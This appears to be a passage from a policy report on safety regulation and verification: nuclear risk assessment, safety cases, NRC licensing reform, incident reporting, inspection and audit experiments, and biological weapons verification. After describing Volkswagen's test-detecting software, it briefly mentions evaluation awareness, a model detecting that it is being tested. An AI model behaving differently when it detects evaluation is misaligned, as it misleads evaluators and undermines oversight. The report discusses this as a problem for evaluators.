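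The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose that one in ten shutdown failures is caused by an electrical fire that also destroys the backup. The backup then fails in 10.9% of shutdown failures instead of 1%, and large releases become about eleven times as frequent. Wellock describes a real case of a shared cause, in which a defect disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. The manufacturer General Electric nevertheless put the odds of a disturbance in which shutdown failed at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called "nonsense".

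Operating records cannot settle such disputes. To show with 95% confidence that an accident happens less than once in 10 million reactor-years, a regulator would need about 30 million reactor-years without one. A fleet of 1,000 reactors would take 30,000 years to accumulate that many.

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try to estimate accident probabilities for a whole plant. His team published *The Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Its summary presented very low probabilities with far more confidence than the data allowed. The physicist Harold Lewis led a group of outside reviewers, who praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary.

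Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the fuel melted. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* points out that Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as significant causes of meltdown. Much of the official safety analysis had concentrated on large pipe breaks instead. The accident led utilities to share incident reports. The investigations that followed called for greater use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important in licensing reviews.

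The accident showed that Rasmussen's method could find weak points that engineers relying on a list of worst cases had neglected, though a single accident could not show that his probabilities were right. Risk assessment is still more trustworthy for comparing designs or finding faults than for proving that a plant is safe.

### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire then burst pipelines carrying gas to and from other platforms, and 167 people died, many of them in the living quarters, waiting for helicopters that could not land. An inspector from the Department of Energy had visited the platform the month before but had not found the faults that contributed to the disaster.

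Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry. In *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990) he judged the inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. The existing rules mostly specified equipment, such as fire pumps and lifeboats, so an operator could comply without studying how a fire might spread across the platform. Cullen recommended that each operator do that study and submit it as a safety case. He also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

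Regulations followed in 1992, and from late 1995 no platform in British waters could operate without a safety case that the HSE had accepted. The operator had to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable". In British law this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The operator also had to show that its management system could keep the precautions working.

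A safety case links claims to evidence. For example, an operator might claim that the crew could shelter in the living quarters for two hours during a gas fire. It would then list every route by which smoke or flame could reach the quarters and explain what would block each one. The evidence could include fire tests on the walls, a calculation of how much gas a burst pipeline would release, and the times recorded in evacuation drills. An HSE assessor can challenge any step, perhaps by asking what happens if an explosion damages the wall before the fire starts.

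No British platform has had a fire as deadly since. But in the same years operators also fitted emergency valves to pipelines and rebuilt shelters, and they had a new regulator, so this record cannot be credited to safety cases alone. An accepted safety case also did not guarantee good maintenance. When the HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations between 2004 and 2007, it found safety-critical equipment in poor condition on many of them.

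### When the proof becomes paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a type of patrol plane that had been in service for more than 30 years. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaked fuel had most likely touched a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod, completed the year before, had classed a fire in that part of the aircraft as improbable.

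Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had handed it over with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. He thought the underlying fault was that everyone involved assumed the plane was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, so they treated the safety case as a form to complete. He also criticized safety cases in general, saying that many were too long for anyone to use and that companies often paid consultants to write them instead of asking the people who flew or repaired the equipment.

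Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", and he wanted them to be short and written mainly by the people who run the equipment. Another defence of safety cases is that the Nimrod case did not control permission to operate in the way an offshore case does. The aircraft was already flying, and the team responsible for keeping it in service also approved the document. An offshore operator has to convince a separate regulator, which can stop production.

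Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) in effect responds to her criticism by asking authors to record the doubts that could defeat each claim and then answer them. This is sensible, but a company can draft weak doubts as easily as weak claims. The method still depends on a reviewer who knows enough to find the missing objection and has the power to reject the safety case. This matters for AI developers who now write safety cases for their models.

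### Part 53 and a licence for any reactor

In January 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would work for any reactor technology, with a deadline of December 2027. The NRC approved the resulting rules, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, and they took effect on 29 April. Companies can still choose Part 50 or 52 instead.

Even a fairly fast rulemaking of this kind took more than seven years. Staff began work on the text in 2020 and by early 2024 had held 24 public meetings and another 16 with the advisory committee, according to POWER's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule*. Their 2023 draft offered two routes, one based on risk assessment and one closer to the traditional method. The commissioners rejected the second route in March 2024. The NRC formally proposed the rule that October and issued the final version almost two years ahead of the deadline (NRC,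 2026).

An applicant under Part 53 must build what amounts to a safety case. It analyzes what could go wrong with its design, using probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method or a mixture. The results determine which accidents it studies in detail and which equipment needs the strictest treatment, and it must update the analysis at least every five years. The rule, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, keeps some of the older approach. For design-basis accidents, the applicant must make conservative assumptions and rely only on safety-grade equipment and approved human actions.

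The rule also keeps a fixed dose limit for those accidents. A person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in any two-hour period after the release begins, according to CustomsMobile. This limit is the core of the rule, and it applies equally to reactors cooled by water, salt or gas. The NRC calls the approach performance-based, but reviewers judge the model the applicant uses to predict the dose rather than measured results.

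Part 53 sets no numerical limit for other accidents. The applicant proposes its own measures of total risk and its own targets. The eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires these to be "acceptable to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission". The NRC was still collecting comments on draft guidance about acceptable measures in September 2026.

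Part 53 omits many requirements found in older rules. Those rules require key safety systems to keep working after any single component fails, however unlikely or harmless the failure. Part 53 replaces this test with the overall risk analysis. It also drops the separate study of a large aircraft hitting the plant, on the grounds that the wider analysis covers such damage. Companies can justify smaller crews and remote operation, and in some cases a site in a populated area. They may use several barriers, such as coatings on the fuel, in place of one large containment building.

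The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, welcomes most of this in *Part 53* but complains that the rule never clearly defines "safe enough". It argues that the burden of proof has not become lighter, because applicants must now defend a standard as well as meet it. That seems right, and it makes the NRC's work harder too, because judging whether an unfamiliar risk model has left out an important accident takes more skill than checking that a plant has two pumps.

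### The argument over speed

Licensing explains little of why so few new US reactors have been completed. High construction costs and cheap natural gas did more to prevent it. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* argues for reform by citing the fact that only two reactors became operational under the previous process in nearly 40 years. Those two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, are the only ones completed under Part 52. The NRC issued their combined licences in 2012, about four years after the application, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024. It also issued combined licences for twelve other reactors that no company finished building.

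The better argument is that licensing can delay construction and make new designs more expensive. Part 52 fixes many design details in the licence, so the NRC had to approve changes to them while Vogtle was being built. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* reports that the NRC now accepts that some of those changes may not have mattered for safety. Small companies with new designs also have less money to spend on a long review. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect Part 53 to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve application costs, but no reactor licensed under Part 53 has yet run.

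President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went much further. It required the NRC to make a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It also directed the agency to reduce the advisory committee to the legal minimum, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear*.

By November 2026 the NRC had completed several of the changes. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for mandatory hearings from May. In October the agency let applicants for commercial licences reuse test data and analysis from reactor projects run by the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense. A rule published on 3 November sorts disputed cases into three tracks by complexity, and the NRC expects to finish even the most complex in about 11 to 13.5 months, according to the National Law Review.

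A larger, 553-page proposal from July 2026 was still pending. It would rewrite much of Parts 50 and 52, and the NRC hoped to send the commissioners a final version around the end of the year. A companion proposal would leave existing dose limits in place but remove the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which closely resembles the standard at the centre of Britain's offshore regulations. NRC officials argue that the requirement has led plants to spend heavily on reducing doses that are already very low.

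Critics doubt that the NRC can work faster and remain independent. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. Staff have been leaving faster than normal, and the White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more jobs. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. Opponents of the October rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that applicants could use military or Energy Department approvals to get around civilian review. The NRC answered that it would still evaluate every commercial project independently, and added a passage to the rule confirming that safety standards had not changed.

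In response to public comment, the NRC also dropped a plan to limit which non-lawyers could represent the public at hearings. The loss of staff is harder to fix by rewording rules. Part 53 depends on reviewers who can challenge a risk model for a reactor that nobody has operated, and the experienced staff who left were the best able to do that. Nothing on the record by November 2026 shows that the NRC had approved an unsafe reactor, but a bad approval might not become apparent for decades.

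### Covert tests of licences for radioactive material

The NRC receives few reactor applications and spends years reviewing them. The NRC and state regulators also license thousands of hospitals, building firms and other users of radioactive material, after a much shorter review. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has covertly tested the licensing of these users.

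In 2007 the GAO reported that it had obtained a genuine licence from the NRC in one of two attempts. The NRC briefly suspended this licensing work, then introduced stricter checks, including visits to or meetings with unfamiliar applicants. In a second round, reported in 2016, regulators stopped two of three attempts but granted a licence in the third. The NRC and the states responded with new guidance and more training for reviewers. These tests are too few to give a failure rate, though one success is worrying when the material could be used in a radiological weapon.

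The GAO reported in 2022 that its investigators had managed to buy radioactive material of a kind that can seriously injure people. The NRC was already preparing stricter rules for material in that category, but rulemaking takes years, so the GAO urged it to tighten its controls immediately.

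## Incident reports and inspections in hazardous industry since the 1970s

A licence reflects what the applicant and the regulator know when it is granted, but much of what matters emerges later, while the plant is running. Between 1976 and 1984, three accidents happened, or did more harm than necessary, because people with important information did not get it to those who could have used it. Governments responded with several kinds of reporting duty. Economists have since tested whether inspections, audits and disclosure change what firms do, sometimes through experiments. Nobody has tried such experiments with reactor licences.

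### Seveso, Three Mile Island and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated at a chemical plant north of Milan and released a toxic cloud over the nearby town of Seveso. The plant made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of disinfectants and weedkillers. Chemists knew that overheating it could produce dioxin, which is extremely poisonous, because earlier accidents at similar plants had made workers ill. But the local authorities did not know this. The company soon warned residents not to eat vegetables from their gardens, but took more than a week to tell officials that its laboratory had found dioxin. Officials began evacuating the worst-hit area about two weeks after the release. Nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease.

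The European Community's Seveso Directive of 1982 required firms to tell the authorities which dangerous substances they held and how an accident might happen. People living nearby had to receive safety instructions in advance. Governments also had to report major accidents to the European Commission, so that plant operators in other countries could learn from them.

Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a report had warned of the danger, but the people who could have acted on it did not. Eighteen months earlier, a similar incident had occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In both cases, the same type of valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling too soon, but the Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both reactors. In a memo of February 1978, one of its engineers, Bert Dunn, warned that the same mistake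 at full power could uncover the fuel. He wanted the company to send operators new instructions, but his colleagues were still discussing the idea when fuel melted at Three Mile Island. The NRC also knew about the Ohio incident but did not warn other plants.

The accident at Bhopal, India, was by far the deadliest. One night in December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant and killed several thousand people. In 1982, a company team from the United States had listed serious safety faults at the plant. Three months before the leak, engineers at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, warned that a runaway reaction could occur in their tanks of the same chemical, but the company did not pass the warning to Bhopal. Most residents did not know what the plant stored, or that a wet cloth over the face would give some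 protection. Doctors had to treat victims without knowing what they had inhaled.

Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were, because engineers write many memos about accidents that never happen. The Ohio case is the hardest to excuse, since the failure had already occurred in a working reactor. It also shows that a duty to write reports achieves little unless someone is responsible for comparing them and informing other plants.

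### Who reports, and to whom

Under a rule in force since 1984, US reactor owners must file a licensee event report with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when, for example, the licence conditions require a shutdown, a safety barrier is seriously damaged, or something could have stopped a safety system from working. They must also report any single cause that disables equipment in separate systems, a kind of failure that can invalidate a probabilistic risk assessment. Owners must telephone the NRC about urgent events within hours and send the written report within 60 days of discovering the event. The report describes the sequence of events, the cause, the repairs and any similar events at the plant.

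The NRC publishes these reports and can penalise the owner for violations they reveal, although it usually treats minor ones leniently if the owner found and fixed them. Federal law separately protects workers who raise safety concerns from employer retaliation. The rule's weakness is that it requires reports only of the kinds of trouble that the NRC already recognises, so an operator who nearly misreads a badly designed control panel may not have to report it.

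Aviation has a system for reporting mistakes that could cause accidents. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what their landing clearance allowed. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, and United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to tell other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA, which could not suspend licences, took over the reports in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

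Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send ASRS a report about anything they think unsafe. NASA's analysts read it, may phone the reporter, and then remove the names and return the slip that identifies the sender. They warn the FAA or the manufacturer about urgent hazards and put selected reports in a public database. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Pilots also have an incentive to report quickly, because if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will waive the penalty provided that the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years.

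ASRS has received more than two million reports, but nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. A rise in reports about one runway may mean the runway has become more dangerous, or that one airline has told its pilots to report more often. US airline flying has become far safer since 1976, but airliners also gained instruments that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, so not all of the improvement is due to ASRS.

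In August 1985, after the Bhopal disaster, a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. The next year Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which made sites' chemical releases public. It covers factories and some other sites with the equivalent of at least ten full-time workers. A site must normally report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. By 1 July of the following year it must state how much it released into air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each site.

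| | Reactor event reports | ASRS | Toxics Release Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed type of failure or violation | Anything an aviation worker thinks unsafe | Use of a listed chemical above a set amount |
| Deadline | Hours by telephone for urgent events, 60 days in writing | None, but ten days to qualify for a waived penalty | 1 July of the following year |
| Who sees it | The NRC, then the public | NASA, then others without the names | The EPA and the public |
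| Protection | No immunity for the owner, protection from retaliation for workers | Confidentiality and limits on penalties | None, except that a firm can claim a chemical's name as a trade secret |

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in the inventory's first decade or so. This is weak evidence that disclosure led firms to pollute less, because firms could estimate releases instead of measuring them, some changed how they estimated, and new pollution laws took effect in the same years. An inventory of routine releases also would not have shown Bhopal's residents that a storage tank was full. Other parts of the 1986 Act deal with that danger by requiring firms to tell local emergency planners what they store.

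### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Regulators often let private auditors do part of the checking. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently leaving out some of the measurements.

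*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 plants, which the researchers ran with the regulator. About half the plants, chosen at random, each got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

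Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut this rate by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing better auditors.

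About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Without such penalties, honest audits might change much less.

The researchers introduced the changes as one package, so the trial cannot show what central payment would have achieved without the repeat visits. Their cost estimates suggest that more money alone would have done little. An auditor who had previously taken no measurements would spend about 26,000 rupees more on a proper audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. If nobody checked, a typical auditor would still have earned more by inventing the figures. This matters for AI developers that choose and pay their own outside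 auditors.

### More inspections, or better-aimed ones

The same regulator took part in a second trial, of its own inspections. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, 481 of the 960 heavily polluting plants in the sample received extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which plants received the extra inspections.

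*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial roughly doubled the number of inspections but improved compliance only slightly. The researchers think this was because of which plants the inspectors visited. When the regulator chose for itself, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators. In simulations based on the trial, inspections that the regulator assigned itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the researchers' model of how the regulator and the plants behave, whereas the small effect of the extra inspections was measured directly in the experiment.

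The regulator did well despite having poor information about which plants were dirty, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions. The audit trial suggests that honest audit reports would supply some of this information, so the regulator would know where to send its own inspectors.

Random inspections have had larger effects on workplace safety in California. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the state had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it had not. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and injury costs by 26%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in injury rates is wide, from 2.1% to 17.7%. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales,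 or closed more often.

The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers knew which workplaces the state had picked but not the full list it had picked them from. They had to build a comparison group by matching workplaces on industry, region and other traits. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" in a review that has the same title as the study. It accepted that inspections probably caused at least part of the fall, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

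A later study by the same team used a real lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had run to decide which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports a much smaller effect than in California. Being chosen reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over the inspection year and the next three, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). However, about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and 24% of those not chosen were inspected later, so the comparison understates the effect of an inspection.

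The published version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or about $1,400 per injury prevented, which is very good value even if the true effect is half as large. The paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

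Together with the results from Gujarat, this makes a strong case for targeting inspections rather than choosing sites at random. Regulators should still make some random visits, because a targeting model is based only on what past inspections and reports have revealed, and because a firm that knows it will never be chosen has less reason to take care.

### Telling customers about their water

Disclosure costs a regulator less than inspection. In 1996 Congress required every US community water supplier to produce a yearly report for its customers on contaminants and violations of drinking water standards. The first reports covered 1998. Suppliers serving 10,000 people or more had to mail the report to their customers, while smaller ones could use a newspaper notice and the smallest could provide a copy on request.

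Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Having to mail reports led suppliers to cut total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. A large supplier had previously committed about one violation every two years. Because suppliers were assigned to a rule by size and not at random, something else that affected only large suppliers after 1998 could explain part of the fall.

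Customers cannot switch to another water company, so Bennear and Olmstead suggested in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* that companies respond to disclosure because of political pressure, or the fear of it. They doubted that the companies had learned anything from the reports, since the companies already had to measure contaminants and tell the state about violations.

A later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023), provided evidence to the contrary. It examined more than 46,000 systems and found that health violations fell by about 33% after the law, with the effect lasting at least four years. The method of disclosure made little difference. Neither did customers' income or politics, which is hard to reconcile with political pressure as the cause. The researchers now think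 it more likely that preparing the report led companies to improve their own procedures, although they had no data on those procedures. The 33% estimate is also less certain than the number of systems suggests. Every supplier had to start disclosing at the same time, so the estimate relies heavily on comparing the years before and after the law.

Both studies count recorded violations, which can fall without any change in water quality. Under the bacteria rule then in force, a larger supplier broke the standard if more than 5% of its monthly samples tested positive. If three of its first 40 samples were positive, a rate of 7.5%, it could avoid a violation by taking 20 more that all came back clean, which would lower the rate to 5%. *Sampling out*, an earlier study by Bennear and colleagues, found that some Massachusetts suppliers did take extra samples to avoid violations, and that those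 with the most to gain were the most likely to do so.

Missing reports add to the problem, because a supplier that never tests its water will have a clean record. Baker and colleagues cite a federal audit which estimated that states correctly passed on to the EPA 76% of health violations but only about 16% of failures to test or report. In *Beyond Violations*, Poli, Couleau and colleagues (2026) therefore check whether a supplier reported at all and took enough samples before they look at its violations.

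### Cleaner on the days that count

Air pollution offers a clearer test of such behaviour because satellites can measure it without anyone's cooperation. The EPA lets many monitoring stations take samples only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data and found that particle pollution around these stations was 1.6% lower on sampling days than on other days.

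The average gap was small, but it rose above 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when the county's air had been good. There was also no gap once a station closed, or around stations that sampled every day. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so deliberate cuts in pollution are the best explanation.

Factories probably had help from local governments, because the EPA penalises whole counties for dirty air. Zou found that on sampling days cities were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. Daily sampling would remove the opportunity to cut pollution only on those days. An old EPA estimate puts its cost at about $41,000 per station each year instead of $21,000, or roughly $12 million more a year for all the stations on the six-day schedule.

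Even a daily monitor helps only while it is running. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for monitors that stopped recording on days when the local government had forecast bad air. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. They tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

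Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests with software in its diesel cars. The software detected a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two of the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

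The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions in conditions the software did not detect as a test. More frequent laboratory tests would have failed, because the software would have detected those too. AI evaluators face a related problem called evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested, but this can happen without any engineer intending it.

### Why trials say little about catastrophes

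All these experiments measure frequent events, such as ordinary injuries and excess emissions. A trial of the same kind could not show whether inspections prevent another Bhopal. Suppose a plant has a catastrophic accident once in 10,000 years on average, and inspections halve the risk. If researchers followed 409 inspected plants and 409 uninspected ones for four years, the same group sizes as in the California study, there would be a 78% chance of no catastrophe in either group.

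How large would the trial have to be? If inspections did nothing, half of all accidents would happen in the inspected group. If they halved the risk, a third would. To have an 80% chance of telling these apart at the usual 5% level of significance, the researchers would need about

N = (1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅓ × ⅔))² ÷ (½ − ⅓)² ≈ 68 accidents.

About 45 of the accidents would happen in the group without inspections, and it would take some 450,000 plant-years for that many to occur. In a four-year trial, each group would need more than 110,000 plants. No industry that could cause such a disaster has nearly that many, and no government would let the trial continue after the first few accidents.

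Researchers can sometimes learn how to prevent rare accidents by studying common ones, since poor maintenance can cause both a broken finger and an explosion. But after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005, an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control. An inspection programme that chose its targets by injury rates, as the OSHA study recommends for ordinary injuries, could have sent its inspectors to other sites.

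Reports of near misses are a better guide to this kind of danger, because they can describe the same chain of failures that would cause a disaster under slightly worse conditions. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was the best warning anyone had of the accident at Three Mile Island, but it would not have appeared in injury statistics because it hurt nobody.

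## Finding undeclared weapons programmes, 1972 to 2026

Near-miss reports come from people who want to prevent the next accident, but a government that builds banned weapons wants to hide them and can leave the whole programme out of the accounts and site lists that inspectors rely on. Governments have dealt with this problem differently for biological, nuclear and chemical weapons. For biological weapons, they began with a treaty that had no inspectors.

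### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban the production and possession of a whole class of weapons. Its parties promise never to make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This is the biological version of the general purpose criterion. Because the text lists no specific germs, it applied to genetically engineered ones as soon as scientists learned to make them. It also covers any hostile use of viruses designed with AI, an issue the chair of the current treaty talks raised in August 2026.

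But the treaty set up no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought them of little military use, so it was willing to accept a ban it could not check.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose civilian work on vaccines and medicines concealed weapons research. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

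In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found this credible. Foreign governments could not establish the cause because they had no right to visit. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory.

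Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, concludes that the Biological Weapons Convention relied too heavily on self-reporting and lacked verification.

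Inspections might have helped, but probably less than this suggests. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, and they could choose them well because Pasechnik had described the network. The equipment they saw suited weapons work much better than the civilian research their hosts described. But the hosts had an explanation for each item, and the visitors left with strong suspicions and no admission. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

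### The failed protocol of 2001

The owner of a plutonium plant can compare the material that came in with the material that went out. This method doesn't work for microbes, because they multiply. A state can keep a tiny sample, grow a stock when it wants one and destroy the stock before inspectors arrive. Much of the equipment used to make biological weapons is also used to make vaccines.

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would check activities instead of quantities. Each state would have declared its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. International staff would have visited some declared sites to see whether the declarations were accurate, and asked for an explanation when something looked odd. A state that suspected a serious breach could have requested a full investigation.

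In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that rewording would not make it acceptable. It argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. Meeting the first objection would have made the second worse, because visits thorough enough to catch a cheat would reveal more secrets. Negotiators had already weakened the visits to protect those secrets.

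The American government was probably right that a careful cheat would escape. But supporters of the protocol had a good answer, which was that declarations make hiding a site an offence in itself. Without them, an outsider who finds a suspicious laboratory has to prove what it is for. With them, it may be enough to show that the laboratory should have been on the list. (The authors of the 1946 nuclear plan wanted to ban national enrichment plants for much the same reason.)

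The parties set up a working group in 2022 on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly support the draft, but that Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" verification measures.

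CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, to 93.5% of the draft text. That figure overstates their progress, because agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole document fails. The nearly finished passage on verification only sets out what future discussions of the subject might cover, so adopting it would not start any inspections. The group's last session was due on 7–11 December 2026, before a conference of all the parties in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

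### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. IAEA inspectors usually came twice a year to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and they found all of it accounted for. In other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

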